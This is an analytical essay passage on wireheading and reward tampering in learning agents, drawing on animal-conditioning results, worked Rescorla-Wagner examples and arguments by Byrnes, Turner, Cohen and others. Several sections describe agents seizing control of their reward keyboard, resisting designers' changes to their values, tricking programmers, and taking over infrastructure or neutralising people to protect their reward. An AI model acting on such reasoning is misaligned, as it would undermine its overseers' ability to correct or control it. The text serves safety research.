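The rats in the second row had received eight shocks after seeing the light, as many as those in the first row. Yet they feared it no more than rats that had never been shocked after seeing it. They had noticed the light, because they pressed the bar slightly more the first time it joined the noise than they had for the noise alone. When Kamin gave other rats the noise and light together without a shock, they began treating the combination differently from the noise after one trial. He concluded that animals learn about a cue only if what follows surprises them. The stronger shock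 surprised the rats in the last row, so they learned to fear the light. When Kamin used the stronger shock from the beginning, the noise again blocked learning about the light.

Dudhabhate and Costa report that blocking can also disappear when the experimenter makes the reward smaller or changes its sensory properties. Steinberg's stimulation of dopamine neurons, described earlier, had the same effect. Finders keepers therefore protects an agent only while its predictions remain accurate. If the designers revise the reward function, prediction errors return and the signal concept can again gain value.

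Kamin's results make it plausible that an agent could notice and understand its reward signal without coming to want it. But his rats were learning to fear lights and noises, so applying the result to an agent's concept of its own circuitry is an extrapolation. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* also notes that some researchers have had trouble replicating blocking in rats.

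### Candy that always brings reward, and candy that sometimes fails

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned Kamin's idea about surprise into a formula. *How common is a common error term* gives it as:

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

ΔV is the change in one cue's value, α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome, and λ is the most value the outcome can support. ΣV is the sum of the values of all the cues present, and the model produces blocking because it uses this sum. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Rescorla and Wagner used a single error for all the cues in place of a separate error for each. With separate errors, Kamin's light would have become frightening whatever the rats had learned about the noise.

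We can apply the formula to an agent by treating each active concept as a cue. In the invented examples below, a reward is worth 1 and α × β is 0.1, so the value of each active concept changes by a tenth of the error.

Suppose first that candy always brings reward. After enough candy, the concept of candy has a value of 1. The agent then learns about its reward signal and has the concept of that signal in mind whenever it eats candy. The error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the signal concept gains no value, however much candy the agent eats. If the agent instead learns about the signal while candy is still at 0.8, the remaining error of 0.2 raises both concepts equally until their values add up to 1, which leaves candy at 0.9 and the signal at 0.1.

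Suppose candy brings reward only 8 times in 10, and the signal concept is active on just those eight occasions. Before the agent has this concept, the value of candy settles at around 0.8. When the agent acquires it, each rewarded candy initially produces an error of 0.2 and each unrewarded one an error of −0.8. Over ten candies, the gains and losses for candy cancel out (8 × 0.2 = 2 × 0.8). The signal concept is active only when candy is rewarded, so it gets the gains without the losses and its value rises. This shrinks the errors on rewarded occasions until they no longer make up for the losses, so the value of candy falls. The errors disappear only when the value of candy is 0 and the value of the signal concept is 1.

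| Candies eaten since learning about the signal | Average value of candy | Average value of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

*The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes a similar effect in experiments on "cue validity", where animals learned little about a cue even though the outcome repeatedly followed it. People show the effect too when they judge how strongly two events are related.

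The pessimist in *Self-dialogue* also argues that the people who reward an AI for being helpful will make mistakes, so the AI will see many cases of helpfulness without reward, or reward without helpfulness. It will then form a concept of whatever actually leads to reward, and this concept will grow more attractive at the expense of everything else. The pessimist compares this to how someone who has nearly always enjoyed brownies still wouldn't eat one they knew was poisoned.

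### Why the signal may still not win

However, something in the world may explain equally well why candy sometimes brings no reward. For example, candy may bring reward only when the agent is hungry. "Candy while hungry" then predicts reward perfectly, and if the agent learns this concept first, the signal concept gains no value. If the agent acquires both concepts at the same time and their values update at the same rate, each ends up with a value of 0.5. If a bias makes the signal concept's value update a quarter as fast, it ends up at 0.2 and "candy while hungry" at 0.8.

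The explanation has to cover every failure. If hunger accounts for only one of the two failures in every ten, the signal concept is again the only perfect predictor, and it still ends up with all the value in the long run, although at first it gains value only about half as fast. Mistakes by human raters may be hard to explain by any feature of the task, so they are a more serious problem than candy that fails when the agent is full.

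Another reply is that the signal concept may not be active on exactly the rewarded occasions, and it can affect credit only if it is active by the time credit is assigned. An agent that thinks "this will give me reward" before every candy also has the thought before the two that fail. The thought then predicts reward no better than candy does, and with candy's value at 0.8, it gains no credit on average. If the agent thinks of the signal only after feeling the reward, the thought may come too late. The signal concept gets the credit only if the agent can tell the eight rewarded occasions from the two unrewarded ones in advance, or if credit reaches thoughts that follow the reward. An agent that could monitor its own circuits might meet the first condition.

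The formula can't be used to work out how often that would happen, because it doesn't represent time within a trial. Dudhabhate and Costa mention this limitation and also note that the formula doesn't explain latent inhibition, in which an animal learns more slowly about a cue it has often met without consequences. If concepts behave the same way, an agent that has often thought about its reward circuit without reward following would be slower to start valuing the circuit.

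The formula also treats concepts as separate, but in a neural network they overlap. In a footnote, Turner suggests that agents tend to generalize using concepts they already have. Someone who runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals. In the same way, some of candy's value might spread to a closely associated concept of reward, even if that concept earned no credit itself.

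### Why a weak drive is likely and a strong one is not

On this account, a weak wireheading drive is hard to avoid. An agent that knows about its reward signal will sometimes think about the signal just before a reward that it has not fully predicted, and the concept of the signal will gain some value. Under finders keepers, the concept then keeps that value, just as candy does. In the example where the signal's value ended up at 0.1, it stays there as long as the candy keeps bringing the expected reward. Similarly, a more sensitive test found that Kamin's rats had learned a little about the blocked light, and that they had learned it on the first trial in which the light was added to the noise.

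A strong drive would require nearly all the value to move to the signal, from friends and food as well as from candy. In each case, the older concepts would have to fail to predict reward in ways that nothing else in the world explained, and the signal concept would have to be active early enough to get the credit. Most of an agent's ordinary values would probably have an advantage because they would form before it knew that it had a reward signal. Turner likewise expects generally intelligent agents to develop some values around reward, but weaker ones that appear after others have formed.

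Values that are too high can also fall. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an effect called overexpectation. An animal learns about two cues separately, then gets only the usual reward when they appear together, and its response to each cue weakens. If an agent had come to value candy and the signal at 1 each, it would expect a reward of 2 when both were present but get 1. The prediction errors would then reduce each value to 0.5.

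Byrnes goes further and argues that a strong drive is trivial to avoid, because credit needs to go to something other than reward just once. This argument works only for his 2021 definition of a strong drive. Under his 2022 definition, an agent that values candy at 0.05 and the reward signal at 0.94 still has a strong drive, because it would give up the candy whenever it had to choose between them.

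The strength of the drive also depends on which concepts the agent has. In the examples above, the signal is either present or absent, so its value never exceeds the reward the agent has received. If the agent instead learns a value for each unit of signal, a drive that is weak in everyday life could outweigh its other drives when an enormous amount of signal is available, as happened with the trash robot in the previous section. Trying the signal could also change its value, which is the subject of the next check.

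### Safeguards that act on credit assignment

One option is to hide the moment of reward. In *Self-dialogue*, the optimist imagines that someone has secretly put a radio-controlled device in a person's reward system. The experimenter watches through a one-way mirror and presses a button whenever the person looks at wispy clouds. The person comes to like looking at wispy clouds because they don't know about the button. The optimist is confident that the liking wouldn't vanish at once if the experimenter explained the trick, but isn't sure it would last.

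A designer could do something similar by keeping the reward number out of the world-model's inputs and removing any visible sign that a reward is coming. But this works only as long as the agent cannot read the number from its own memory. The pessimist also points out that a capable AI would understand its situation and know roughly where its rewards come from. Even an agent that never observes its reward signal could learn to predict what its raters will approve of. It would have this concept of approval before the reward arrives, and the concept would predict reward better than helpfulness does whenever the raters make mistakes. The agent might then value approval over helpfulness without wanting the reward signal.

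The two candy examples also suggest making reward more reliable. If helpful actions always bring reward, or if the agent can see why some of them don't, less error remains to be credited to the signal concept. Human raters are unlikely to be perfectly consistent, though, and more reliable reward doesn't help if the reward function consistently rewards the wrong thing.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* proposes a more direct method: find the concept of the reward signal in the world-model and fix its value at neutral, which would hold its V at 0 in the formula whatever the error. If candy fails 2 times in 10, its value then stays at around 0.8 and the signal gains nothing. But the errors continue, and they will raise the value of any other concept that is active on the eight rewarded occasions. If the agent knows about the current in a wire or the press of a button, that concept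 can gain the value instead, and the designers will have replaced one kind of reward tampering with another. To prevent this, they would have to find every concept that predicts reward in this way and fix its value, without also fixing the values of the concepts they want the agent to value.

Finding even one such concept could be difficult. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes gives four reasons for not relying on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained programs. Some entries in a world-model may never make sense to people, like the thousands of unspoken habits that make a salesperson charming. Entries that people can understand may each take careful study, and there may be millions of them. The agent also keeps learning, so a concept that was harmless last week may have changed, and new ones may have formed. Finally, a company that keeps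 pausing its agent to check may lose out to a less careful competitor. Byrnes still supports using interpretability as one part of a safety plan.

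## Checking whether the agent would try the signal directly

The third check is whether anything would lead the agent to produce its own reward signal for the first time. A current-value planner that has never done this judges the idea with values the experience has not yet changed, but one try changes the values it uses for every later decision.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet imagining himself taking it leaves him more or less indifferent. In his account, credit assignment responds strongly to intense experience and hardly at all to hearsay, or to papers on how cocaine affects dopamine. People therefore get addicted to cocaine by using it and not by reading about it. (Not everyone who tries a drug becomes addicted, and a later section gives the rates.)

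*AGI and Wireheading*, a post on the forum of the AI company Numenta, suggests that the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, memorise which patterns of thought have come before reward. Before the first try, the thought "I am going to wirehead now" has no pull because it has never come before reward. The thought "I am going to feel really good" is already associated with reward, but it gives only a weak, indirect push, which concern for one's family can outweigh. After one try, the thought of wireheading has a strong pull. The outcome can therefore depend on the order of events. Someone who already has a family would be horrified at neglecting it for wireheading, while someone already addicted to wireheading might be just as horrified at giving it up for a family.

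An invented example shows how this could happen in a machine. A robot values a clean room at 20 and a press of its reward button at 1, although it has read that a press delivers 100 units of reward. Its learning rate is 0.1, so each press moves the value it gives to pressing a tenth of the remaining distance to 100.

| Presses so far | Value of a press | What the robot chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | A clean room |
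| 1 | 10.9 | A clean room |
| 2 | 19.8 | A clean room |
| 3 | 27.8 | A press |

With a learning rate of 0.5, one press would be enough to make the robot prefer pressing to clean rooms. Blocking would not prevent this, because a press brings far more reward than the robot's values predicted. If a press delivered only 15 units, the robot would keep preferring clean rooms no matter how often it pressed.

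In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes says that telling an agent about its reward button would not have the same effect as pressing it a few times. A brain-like agent needs reward only to learn what it wants, and can then plan how to get it, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed millions of rewards to become very good at Go. In Byrnes's example, one delicious meal at a restaurant is enough to make him want to return, and he can then book a table and work out which bus to take during road construction.

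A commenter on that essay objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, so a more intelligent agent might treat its desire for the button as foreign and remove it. Byrnes replied that people have this conflict because the drug competes with their other innate drives. In his plan, the designers switch off the agent's other drives and erase its learned values before the first press, so nothing competes with the button. An agent that kept its other drives would be harder to win over with a few presses.

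### Random exploration

Learning programs often try random actions to learn their effects, and one of those actions might be tampering with the reward signal. Convergence theorems also give conditions under which a learning method is certain to find the best strategy for collecting reward. If tampering collects the most reward, such a method would seem bound to find it.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner explains the idea with value iteration, a method that keeps a table of each situation's value and repeatedly passes value back to the situations that lead to it. He imagines a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose the drug is worth 100, the journey takes ten steps, and each step multiplies the value by 0.9. The first pass gives the place one step away a value of 90, the second gives the place before that 81, and after ten passes, setting out from home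 is worth about 35. If nothing at home is worth more than 20, the agent leaves to get the drug.

Value iteration can do this because it starts with a complete account of where every action leads and how much reward it brings. An agent that learns from experience has to find this out by acting. If it never takes a certain action, its estimate for that action may stay far too low, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best strategy. Proofs that such agents find the best strategy therefore assume that they keep trying every action in every situation.

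Turner replies that an AI that tried every action would quickly kill itself, so agents in the real world will not explore like that. They need not try wireheading either, and he concludes that the theorems do not apply to them "even in spirit". This removes the guarantee that agents will wirehead, but they still could. The odds depend heavily on how hard the signal is to reach. If rewiring takes ten particular actions in a row, with 20 to choose from each time, a random sequence will succeed about once in 10 trillion attempts. If the agent can reach a button with a single action, a random choice will succeed about once in 20 attempts.

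A capable agent probably wouldn't explore at random. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) points out that random exploration fails in complicated environments, and presents an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more. This kind of curiosity could lead an agent to its own reward circuitry, because it knows little about what would happen there. The agent in the paper avoids this danger by letting a human mentor choose its actions whenever it explores. *The technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, last revised January 2026) suggests that a brain-like agent may need a curiosity drive to become capable, but that its designers could probably switch the drive off later, though they would still have to decide when.

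Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubts that incomplete exploration offers much protection. In a comment on Turner's essay, he argues that an agent that does whatever it expects to be rewarded for will tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so training will come to favour the first agent unless reward matches the task perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden adds that an AI trained on human ratings could almost always do slightly better by working out what the raters would reward. Such an agent could come to want reward through many small gains, without trying anything drastic. Byrnes replies that a training method may favour one way of thinking even when another earns slightly more reward. The second check is relevant to this disagreement because Christiano's argument is strongest when the raters make mistakes that only a concept of reward or approval can predict.

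### Access before the agent understands the button

A young agent might press its reward button because it presses everything within reach. *AGI and Wireheading* predicts that designers will soon discover they can't give a "baby" AI easy access to its reward channel, because it will try the channel at once and then do nothing else. Turner proposes keeping the button away from the AI until it can predict what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby. The forum post is less sure whether an intelligent, self-aware agent would wirehead if it had access to the channel and an explanation of what it does. Its answer is "maybe, maybe not".

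Keeping the button out of reach prevents only the agent's own presses. In Byrnes's button plan, people wait until the agent understands the world and then press the button for it. The agent's understanding does not stop those presses from changing its values. A hardware fault that sent a huge reward could have a similar effect if the agent was thinking about its reward signal at the time.

Designers have an advantage over parents because they can save a copy of the agent and go back to it if something goes wrong. They could also give a copy the button in a simulated world and see what it does, though the forum post warns that any simulation will differ from the real world in ways that may matter. Byrnes says the usual way to fix an agent is to switch it off, change something and train it again. He expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to foresee the intervention and prevent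 it.

### Deliberate testing

An agent might also try the signal as an experiment. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, imagine an agent whose operators type its reward into a computer. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: its reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard, or its reward is how satisfied the operators are. The hypotheses make different predictions only when the number doesn't match the operators' satisfaction. They argue that the agent would gain by taking over the keyboard to find out which hypothesis is right, since it could then adjust its strategy.

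This takes little suspicion. Suppose the agent has 100 days left and honest work brings 1 unit of reward a day. Controlling the keyboard brings 10 units a day if the keyboard hypothesis is true and nothing if the satisfaction hypothesis is true. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the keyboard hypothesis. If it had to choose one strategy for all 100 days, it would expect 100 units from working and 1000p from tampering, so it would tamper if p were above 10%.

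If it can try the keyboard for a day and return to work when no reward comes, the comparison changes:

Work throughout: 100

Test for a day, then decide: 1000p + 99(1 − p) = 99 + 901p

The test is now worthwhile if p is above 1/901, or about 0.1%, because a failed test loses one unit and a successful one gains 900. If the operators would respond to a failed test by shutting the agent down permanently, the threshold goes back up to 10%. If they would shut it down after a day whatever the result, the test could bring at most 10 units and would never be worthwhile, unless the agent could stop them.

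*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent whose observations inform it about its goal. When people send this agent a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something in the world, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. No observation can refute this conclusion, so the agent has a reason to take over its own reward. In the Oxford example, a reward that came while the operators were unhappy would be evidence against the satisfaction hypothesis, but every reward they send goes through the keyboard, so no message from them can be evidence against the keyboard hypothesis.

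The argument for testing assumes a planner that adds up predicted reward, as the formulas above do. A current-value planner that wants trash in the bin would count pieces of trash instead. If it puts away ten pieces a day, it will put away 1000 over the 100 days by working every day, and at most 990 if it spends one day on the test, whatever the value of p. This agent may be very unsure what controls its reward signal, but finding out would not help it put away more trash. It would have a reason to test only if it was curious, already wanted the signal to some extent, or treated reward as evidence about what it ought to want. Ordinary credit assignment does not require the agent to treat reward as evidence, because reward changes a brain-like agent's values either way.

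For agents that plan by predicted reward, Cohen and Hutter propose pessimism. Their agent considers hypotheses in order of probability until they cover a set share of its belief, then chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. In the example, the worst case is 100 units for working and 99 for testing, so the agent works. But this depends on the satisfaction hypothesis being among those it considers. An agent that is 98% sure of the keyboard hypothesis would drop the alternative if the required share were 95%, and keep it if the share were 99%. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, although a mentor who sometimes acts on its behalf might. The proof concerns an idealised agent that no real computer could run. They describe their argument about wireheading as informal and think its worrying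 half deserves more weight than its reassuring half.

### Why an agent might refuse

An agent with access to the signal may still refuse it to protect its present values. The cleaning robot could predict that after three presses it would leave rooms dirty. If it had 100 rooms still to clean, pressing would lose it 2000 by its present values and gain it perhaps a hundred presses worth 1 each. Turner thinks people usually don't wirehead for the same reason, because they care about things like dogs and wireheading would make them stop caring.

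The robot must care about what happens later as well as foresee the change. Byrnes notes that some of people's preferences are about the future and some are not. A robot that only liked the act of cleaning, and didn't care whether rooms would be clean next month, would have little reason to protect its future habits.

In the comments on Turner's essay, Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it could also predict the reward itself, and would then seek it. Turner replied that people noticed how vices reinforce themselves long before they knew anything about reward circuitry, and that an AI could avoid a vice in the same way. Cannell is right about an agent that chooses plans by their predicted reward, but one that judges plans by its current values can make both predictions and still reject a plan to seek the reward.

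Still, a single lapse can change the agent's values, so it has to refuse every time. If it had a 1 in 1000 chance of giving in on any given day, the chance that it would have tried the signal within 1000 days would be about 63%. It could lapse without its values changing first, since a brain-like agent may rate the same plan differently depending on how it thinks of it. An agent that understood this about itself might decide to put the signal permanently out of its reach.

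### Taking over the reward machinery to protect its values

The same foresight gives the agent a reason to keep others from controlling the signal. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope, who helped develop its argument, as saying that an AI would probably want control over its reward button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. Pope regards this as seeking power rather than reward.

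Byrnes makes a similar point in *The technical alignment problem*. An AI that wants to cure cancer can see that it will not do so if its programmers give it another goal, so it has a reason to trick them into leaving its goal alone. An agent that wants people to be able to correct it is an exception. Early in training, an agent does not yet want this but is too incompetent to interfere. Later it could interfere, so by then it must accept the process that changes its values. Byrnes calls the transition between these two stages "terrifying", and he doesn't think it is realistic to make interference impossible for a highly intelligent agent.

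Turner's advice to keep the button away until the agent can predict its effects carries a risk. An agent that understands the button well enough to refuse it may also understand that its designers can use the button to change what it wants. Waiting makes an accidental first try less likely, but it may also give the agent time to learn how to resist its designers.

Cutting the wire would not preserve the robot's values. Without reward, every clean room would produce a negative prediction error, and the robot would gradually stop valuing clean rooms, just as the rat's sound loses value when the cheese stops coming. To prevent this, the robot would have to block the updates themselves or send itself exactly as much reward as it expected. An observer could easily mistake the second method for wireheading. The size of the signal would help to tell them apart, because a robot protecting its values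 would keep the signal at its usual level and a wireheading robot would raise it.

### How a weak drive could become a strong one

A weak wireheading drive may be enough to make an agent try the signal once. The cleaning robot values a press at 1, so it will press the button when it has no room to clean, and it does so in its first three spare moments. It hasn't neglected any cleaning so far, but it now values a press at 27.8 and a clean room at 20, so it will leave the next room dirty. The robot acted on its current values at every step, and only predicting this outcome could have stopped it.

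Byrnes also suggests that an agent with a weak drive might deliberately give itself a strong one. If it couldn't edit its own program, it might still influence credit assignment through its thoughts. People can't cry at will, but Byrnes can bring on a few tears by imagining kittens shivering in the rain. In the same way, an agent could think about its reward signal just before rewards it hadn't fully predicted, so that the signal got some of the credit.

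Byrnes expects that an agent that wants something will usually also want to go on wanting it, because the desire makes the outcome more likely. An agent with a weak desire for the signal would then have a weak reason to strengthen that desire. But its other desires would give it reasons not to, and they should prevail as long as they are stronger. Deliberate conversion therefore seems less likely than gradual conversion, in which the agent doesn't appear to lose anything it cares about with any single press.

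### Why a wireheading agent could be dangerous

*AGI and Wireheading* considers it possible that a wireheading AI would be unable to plan, like someone in the middle of an intense drug high. If a flood of reward disrupts the agent's thinking, as a flood of dopamine may do in people, someone can switch it off. But designers might build, intentionally or not, an agent that thinks normally at any level of reward, and such an agent could go on defending its supply of reward.

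Byrnes partly accepts the comparison between wireheading and a drug high but points out that the agent plans beforehand, while it can still think clearly. To stop people from shutting it down, it might first take control of its surroundings or the power grid, or build another AI to guard it while it wireheads.

In the Oxford example, if the operators shut the agent down after one day at the keyboard, it gets 10 units of reward, compared with 100 for honest work. If it could keep them away for all 100 days, it would get 1000. If a failed attempt brings nothing, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 10%. If the keyboard could deliver 100 units a day, the agent would accept any chance above 1%.

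Cohen and colleagues concluded in 2021 that, in general, an agent that maximises reward and is able to take over the world would do so and neutralise anyone who might interfere, because it could then have maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime. In an article for The Decoder about the 2022 paper, Cohen and Hutter warned that humanity would probably not survive if someone deployed a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent. This conclusion is about agents that plan for reward. It would extend to a brain-like agent if it had developed a strong wireheading drive and cared about its reward far into the future.

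The 2021 paper also describes a design meant to remove the motive. Its agent cares only about reward in the current episode, which it spends in a sealed room with an operator. The episode ends when the operator leaves, so by the time the agent's actions can affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it cares about. Cohen and colleagues prove, under one further assumption, that the agent eventually learns it would gain nothing by intervening outside. Like the pessimistic agent, it needs far more computing power than anyone could supply. Its designers can write the time limit into its planner, but a brain-like agent learns its desires and might come to care about what happens after the operator leaves.

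Another proposal is to use a reward that the agent can't produce. *Reward button alignment* quotes a scheme from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI values secret number sequences that its operators generated before they built it. The operators hand out the sequences one at a time and destroy the rest if the AI tries to seize them. The AI can't obtain them by wireheading, but Bostrom warns that it might not trust the operators to keep handing them out and might decide that seizing them was less risky. Byrnes thinks the sequences would be only slightly better than a button on a wall.

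## Checking what intelligence and self-knowledge change

The fourth check is whether the earlier answers would change as the agent became more intelligent and learned more about its reward circuitry. Researchers disagree about the direction of the change. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who previously studied dopamine and decision-making, expects smarter agents to pursue reward more strictly. Tomasik (2014) suggests that most agents will avoid wireheading, because they are either too simple to know how to do it or intelligent enough to see that it would defeat their present goals. Tomasik calls this argument speculative and mentions having heard of AI programs that did wirehead.

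### More accurate planning

Herd has to explain why people, who plan with a world-model when a decision matters, often seem to care about things other than reward. They die for causes, and they usually say they would refuse a machine that simulated a perfectly happy life. He answers that people do optimise reward, but badly, because they can't add up every future reward. Instead, they imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each one seems.

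Suppose such a machine offers 100 pleasant days worth 1 unit of reward each, and the thought of leaving one's family to grieve counts for −20. The total is 80, so a planner that added everything up would accept. Someone who pictures only one pleasant day and the grief, and averages the two, gets −9.5 and refuses. Herd expects more rational people, and AI systems that plan with a world-model, to make fewer mistakes of this kind. He points to hedonists with a lot of time and money who say they love "new experiences", whatever those are.

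This explanation works only if people judge the machine by the reward they predict. A current-value planner that cares about its family counts the grief because the family will suffer, and picturing the future more accurately would only show it more of that suffering. Better planning would therefore make a reward-predicting agent more willing to enter and a current-value planner less willing, so Herd's conclusion depends on the answer to the first check. He is most confident about agents that choose whatever has the highest estimated sum of future rewards. He thinks people very roughly work this way, which Byrnes denies, and he isn't sure how anyone could test it. One possible test is to remind people that they wouldn't know about the grief once they were inside the machine, so it wouldn't reduce their reward. This should make them more willing to enter if Herd is right, but make little difference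 if they care about their families directly.

Tomasik describes a parent whose utility is the parent's own happiness plus half the happiness of each child. Suppose the parent and two children each have a happiness of 6, which gives the parent a utility of 12. A machine could raise the parent's happiness to 10 by convincing the parent that everyone is happy, but the neglected children would fall to 1 each. The parent refuses because that future has a utility of only 11 by the parent's present values. Once inside the machine, the parent would believe that all three were at 10 and would calculate a utility of 20. In Tomasik's view, whether an agent wireheads depends on whether it judges an action by the values it has before the action or by those it will have afterwards.

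Greater intelligence can also lead this parent to enter the machine. If a better machine raised the parent's happiness to 12, the total would be 13 and the parent would enter. A more inventive agent can find stronger machines, so a desire that never affected its choices may begin to affect them without growing stronger. Greater intelligence could therefore make a weak wireheading drive dangerous, unless the value the agent places on the signal is capped low enough.

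### A planner inside a simpler learner

Turner limits his argument to model-free methods. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replies that this limit gives little protection, because a model-free method can produce a program that plans.

Gwern's example is a two-armed bandit, a gambling machine with one arm that pays 1 and another that pays 0. A model-free method trains a small network that has no inputs and can only choose an arm. The left arm pays, so the network learns to choose left. It has learned a habit and doesn't pursue reward, so if someone stops the training and swaps the arms, it keeps choosing left. If training resumes, the network slowly unlearns the old choice, and it has to relearn just as slowly after every later swap.

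The same method then trains a recurrent network, which has a memory and this time receives a record of its past rewards as an input. After training, the network is frozen so that it can't learn any further, and the arms are swapped again. The network chooses the wrong arm a few times, say five, and then abruptly switches to the right one. Training has taught it to infer that the arms have probably changed places.

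An invented example shows why it might take five failures. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the bad arm 25%, and the network starts with a 1% estimate that the arms have just swapped. A failure is three times as likely on the bad arm as on the good one, so each failure triples the odds of a swap. The estimate rises from 1% to 3%, 8%, 21% and then 45% over the first four failures. The fifth raises it to 71%, and the network switches.

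This planner tracks reward, but the bandit can't show whether it wants the number in its record or the arm that pays, because the two always go together. Gwern adds that if another input showed which arm was paying, the network would learn to use it and could switch arms without failing first. A third lever that writes a 1 into the network's record but pays nothing could separate the two possibilities. A planner that wants the number would keep pulling this lever, while one that wants the paying arm would ignore the lever and its false 1s.

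The network's choice would depend on its training. If the lever had been there from the beginning and had changed only the record, the network would have learned to leave it alone. If pulling it had also raised the reward used in training, the network would have learned to pull it. If the lever had never appeared in training, there is no reason in this example to expect one choice over the other. Gwern compares the planner to AlphaZero, the game-playing program, which searches through possible moves for the best result. AlphaZero does this very effectively, but it searches only board positions, none of which includes the computer's memory.

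Gwern's example therefore shows that a model-free training method can produce a program with goals, but not that the program's goal will be the reward signal. The example also depends on the arms changing places. If the left arm had always brought reward, the network would have gained nothing by tracking reward. A brain-like agent could likewise acquire a habit of working out what currently brings reward and then doing it, and would be more likely to if its designers kept revising the reward function.

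Gwern also points out that learning can go in the opposite direction, from planning to a simple rule. Once a planner has solved the bandit, a rule such as "switch arms if too few recent choices were rewarded" can replace it and use a fraction of the computation. The rule contains no plan and no model of the machine, so two programs can behave similarly in a simple test but act very differently when offered the third lever.

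### From the button to the wire

In 2025 Byrnes and a commenter debated whether understanding by itself changes desire, in the comments under Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). The essay is a reply to David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers who had proposed agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Byrnes uses people who avoid addictive drugs to show that learned values can prevail over the reward function. The drug would bring a large reward, but these people's value functions rate taking it as bad, so they never take it. Some people even change how their reward function will respond. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects.

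The commenter thought that any such attachment to the world would be delicate. Suppose an agent gets reward whenever someone presses a button. A very unintelligent agent will enjoy watching videos of the button, because they look the same as the real thing. A slightly smarter agent will want someone to press the real button. An even smarter one will notice the wire behind the button, and then the reward circuit at the end of the wire. What the agent wants will change as its understanding grows, so the designers would have to get its level of understanding exactly right.

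Byrnes answered that the agent he had in mind already understands buttons and keeps a drawer of them in its basement for its own projects. It can know all about the wire and still want only the button pressed. His *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) makes the same distinction between knowing and wanting in general terms. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone a belief but no desire, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it creates a desire. The agent in the example may think that pressing the connected button is the best thing in the world. Understanding the circuit then gives it two reasons to leave the wire alone, because shorting the wire would ruin the button and also make the agent stop caring about the button.

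Byrnes's reply about the video helps to settle who is right. An agent that keeps learning would watch the video, get no reward and lose interest, just as a depressed person may stop playing jazz after finding that it no longer gives pleasure. The agent's desire moves from the video to the button because the video brings no reward. A connected button does bring reward, so no prediction error moves the desire on toward the wire.

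But if the connection were loose and one press in five brought nothing, the errors would return. An agent that could tell when current was flowing might then come to want the current, as happened with the signal concept when candy was unreliable. Intelligence matters because a simple agent would have no concept of the current, but even an intelligent agent's desire would shift to the current only if presses sometimes failed. The sequence the commenter describes is a real danger for agents with unreliable rewards, but it doesn't follow from understanding alone.

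A new belief can also change what an existing desire is about. *The technical alignment problem* calls this an ontological crisis and gives the example of a religious person who wants to get into heaven and then decides there is no heaven. A brain-like agent might value something as vague as "things going well". If it learned that its sense of things going well came from a number in its memory, it might decide that the number was what it had always wanted, or that the number was a poor gauge of what it wanted. Reflection could lead to either decision without any new reward. Applying this idea to wireheading is an extrapolation, and Byrnes says it isn't obvious how such crises would turn out. An agent that wanted something definite, such as trash in a bin, would have less room to reinterpret its desire.

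The commenter instead thought that people care about the real world because of evolution. If every mistake is fatal, an individual can't learn from its own rewards, because it dies first. People can survive in such environments because most of the learning already happened through evolution, and culture has added more. The commenter concluded that an agent that learned only from its own rewards would be drawn to wireheading. Designers would have to build concern for reality into the agent or let it acquire that concern by imitation.

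Byrnes agrees that evolution built some things in directly, such as the reflex that makes people vomit. But he thinks evolution often works through the reward function. For example, falls kill people, so evolution gave people an innate fear of heights, and from this fear they learn to avoid cliffs in flexible ways. A brain-like agent would also start with things it hadn't learned, including its reward function and its biases in credit assignment. Byrnes and the commenter disagree about whether those could be enough. Byrnes has no plan for a reward function that would make a superintelligent agent safe, but he guesses that such a function exists because some very intelligent and ambitious people seem to have good values.

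### Why clever people avoid cocaine

Byrnes told the commenter that he likes to think he is pretty smart, yet he doesn't want to take highly addictive drugs. The commenter thought that anyone who learned only from reward would want cocaine, and concluded from this reluctance that evolution must have given people some other attachment. Byrnes thinks that people do learn from reward, but that this doesn't make them want a drug they have never tried.

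Purified cocaine is too recent for evolution to have given people a specific aversion to it. If evolution protects them, it must do so through something more general, such as concern for their families. Byrnes's account has the advantage of explaining why the same person may be indifferent to cocaine before trying it and crave it afterwards. But it must also include foresight to explain why some people actively avoid a drug. Byrnes, for example, has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and he calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration".

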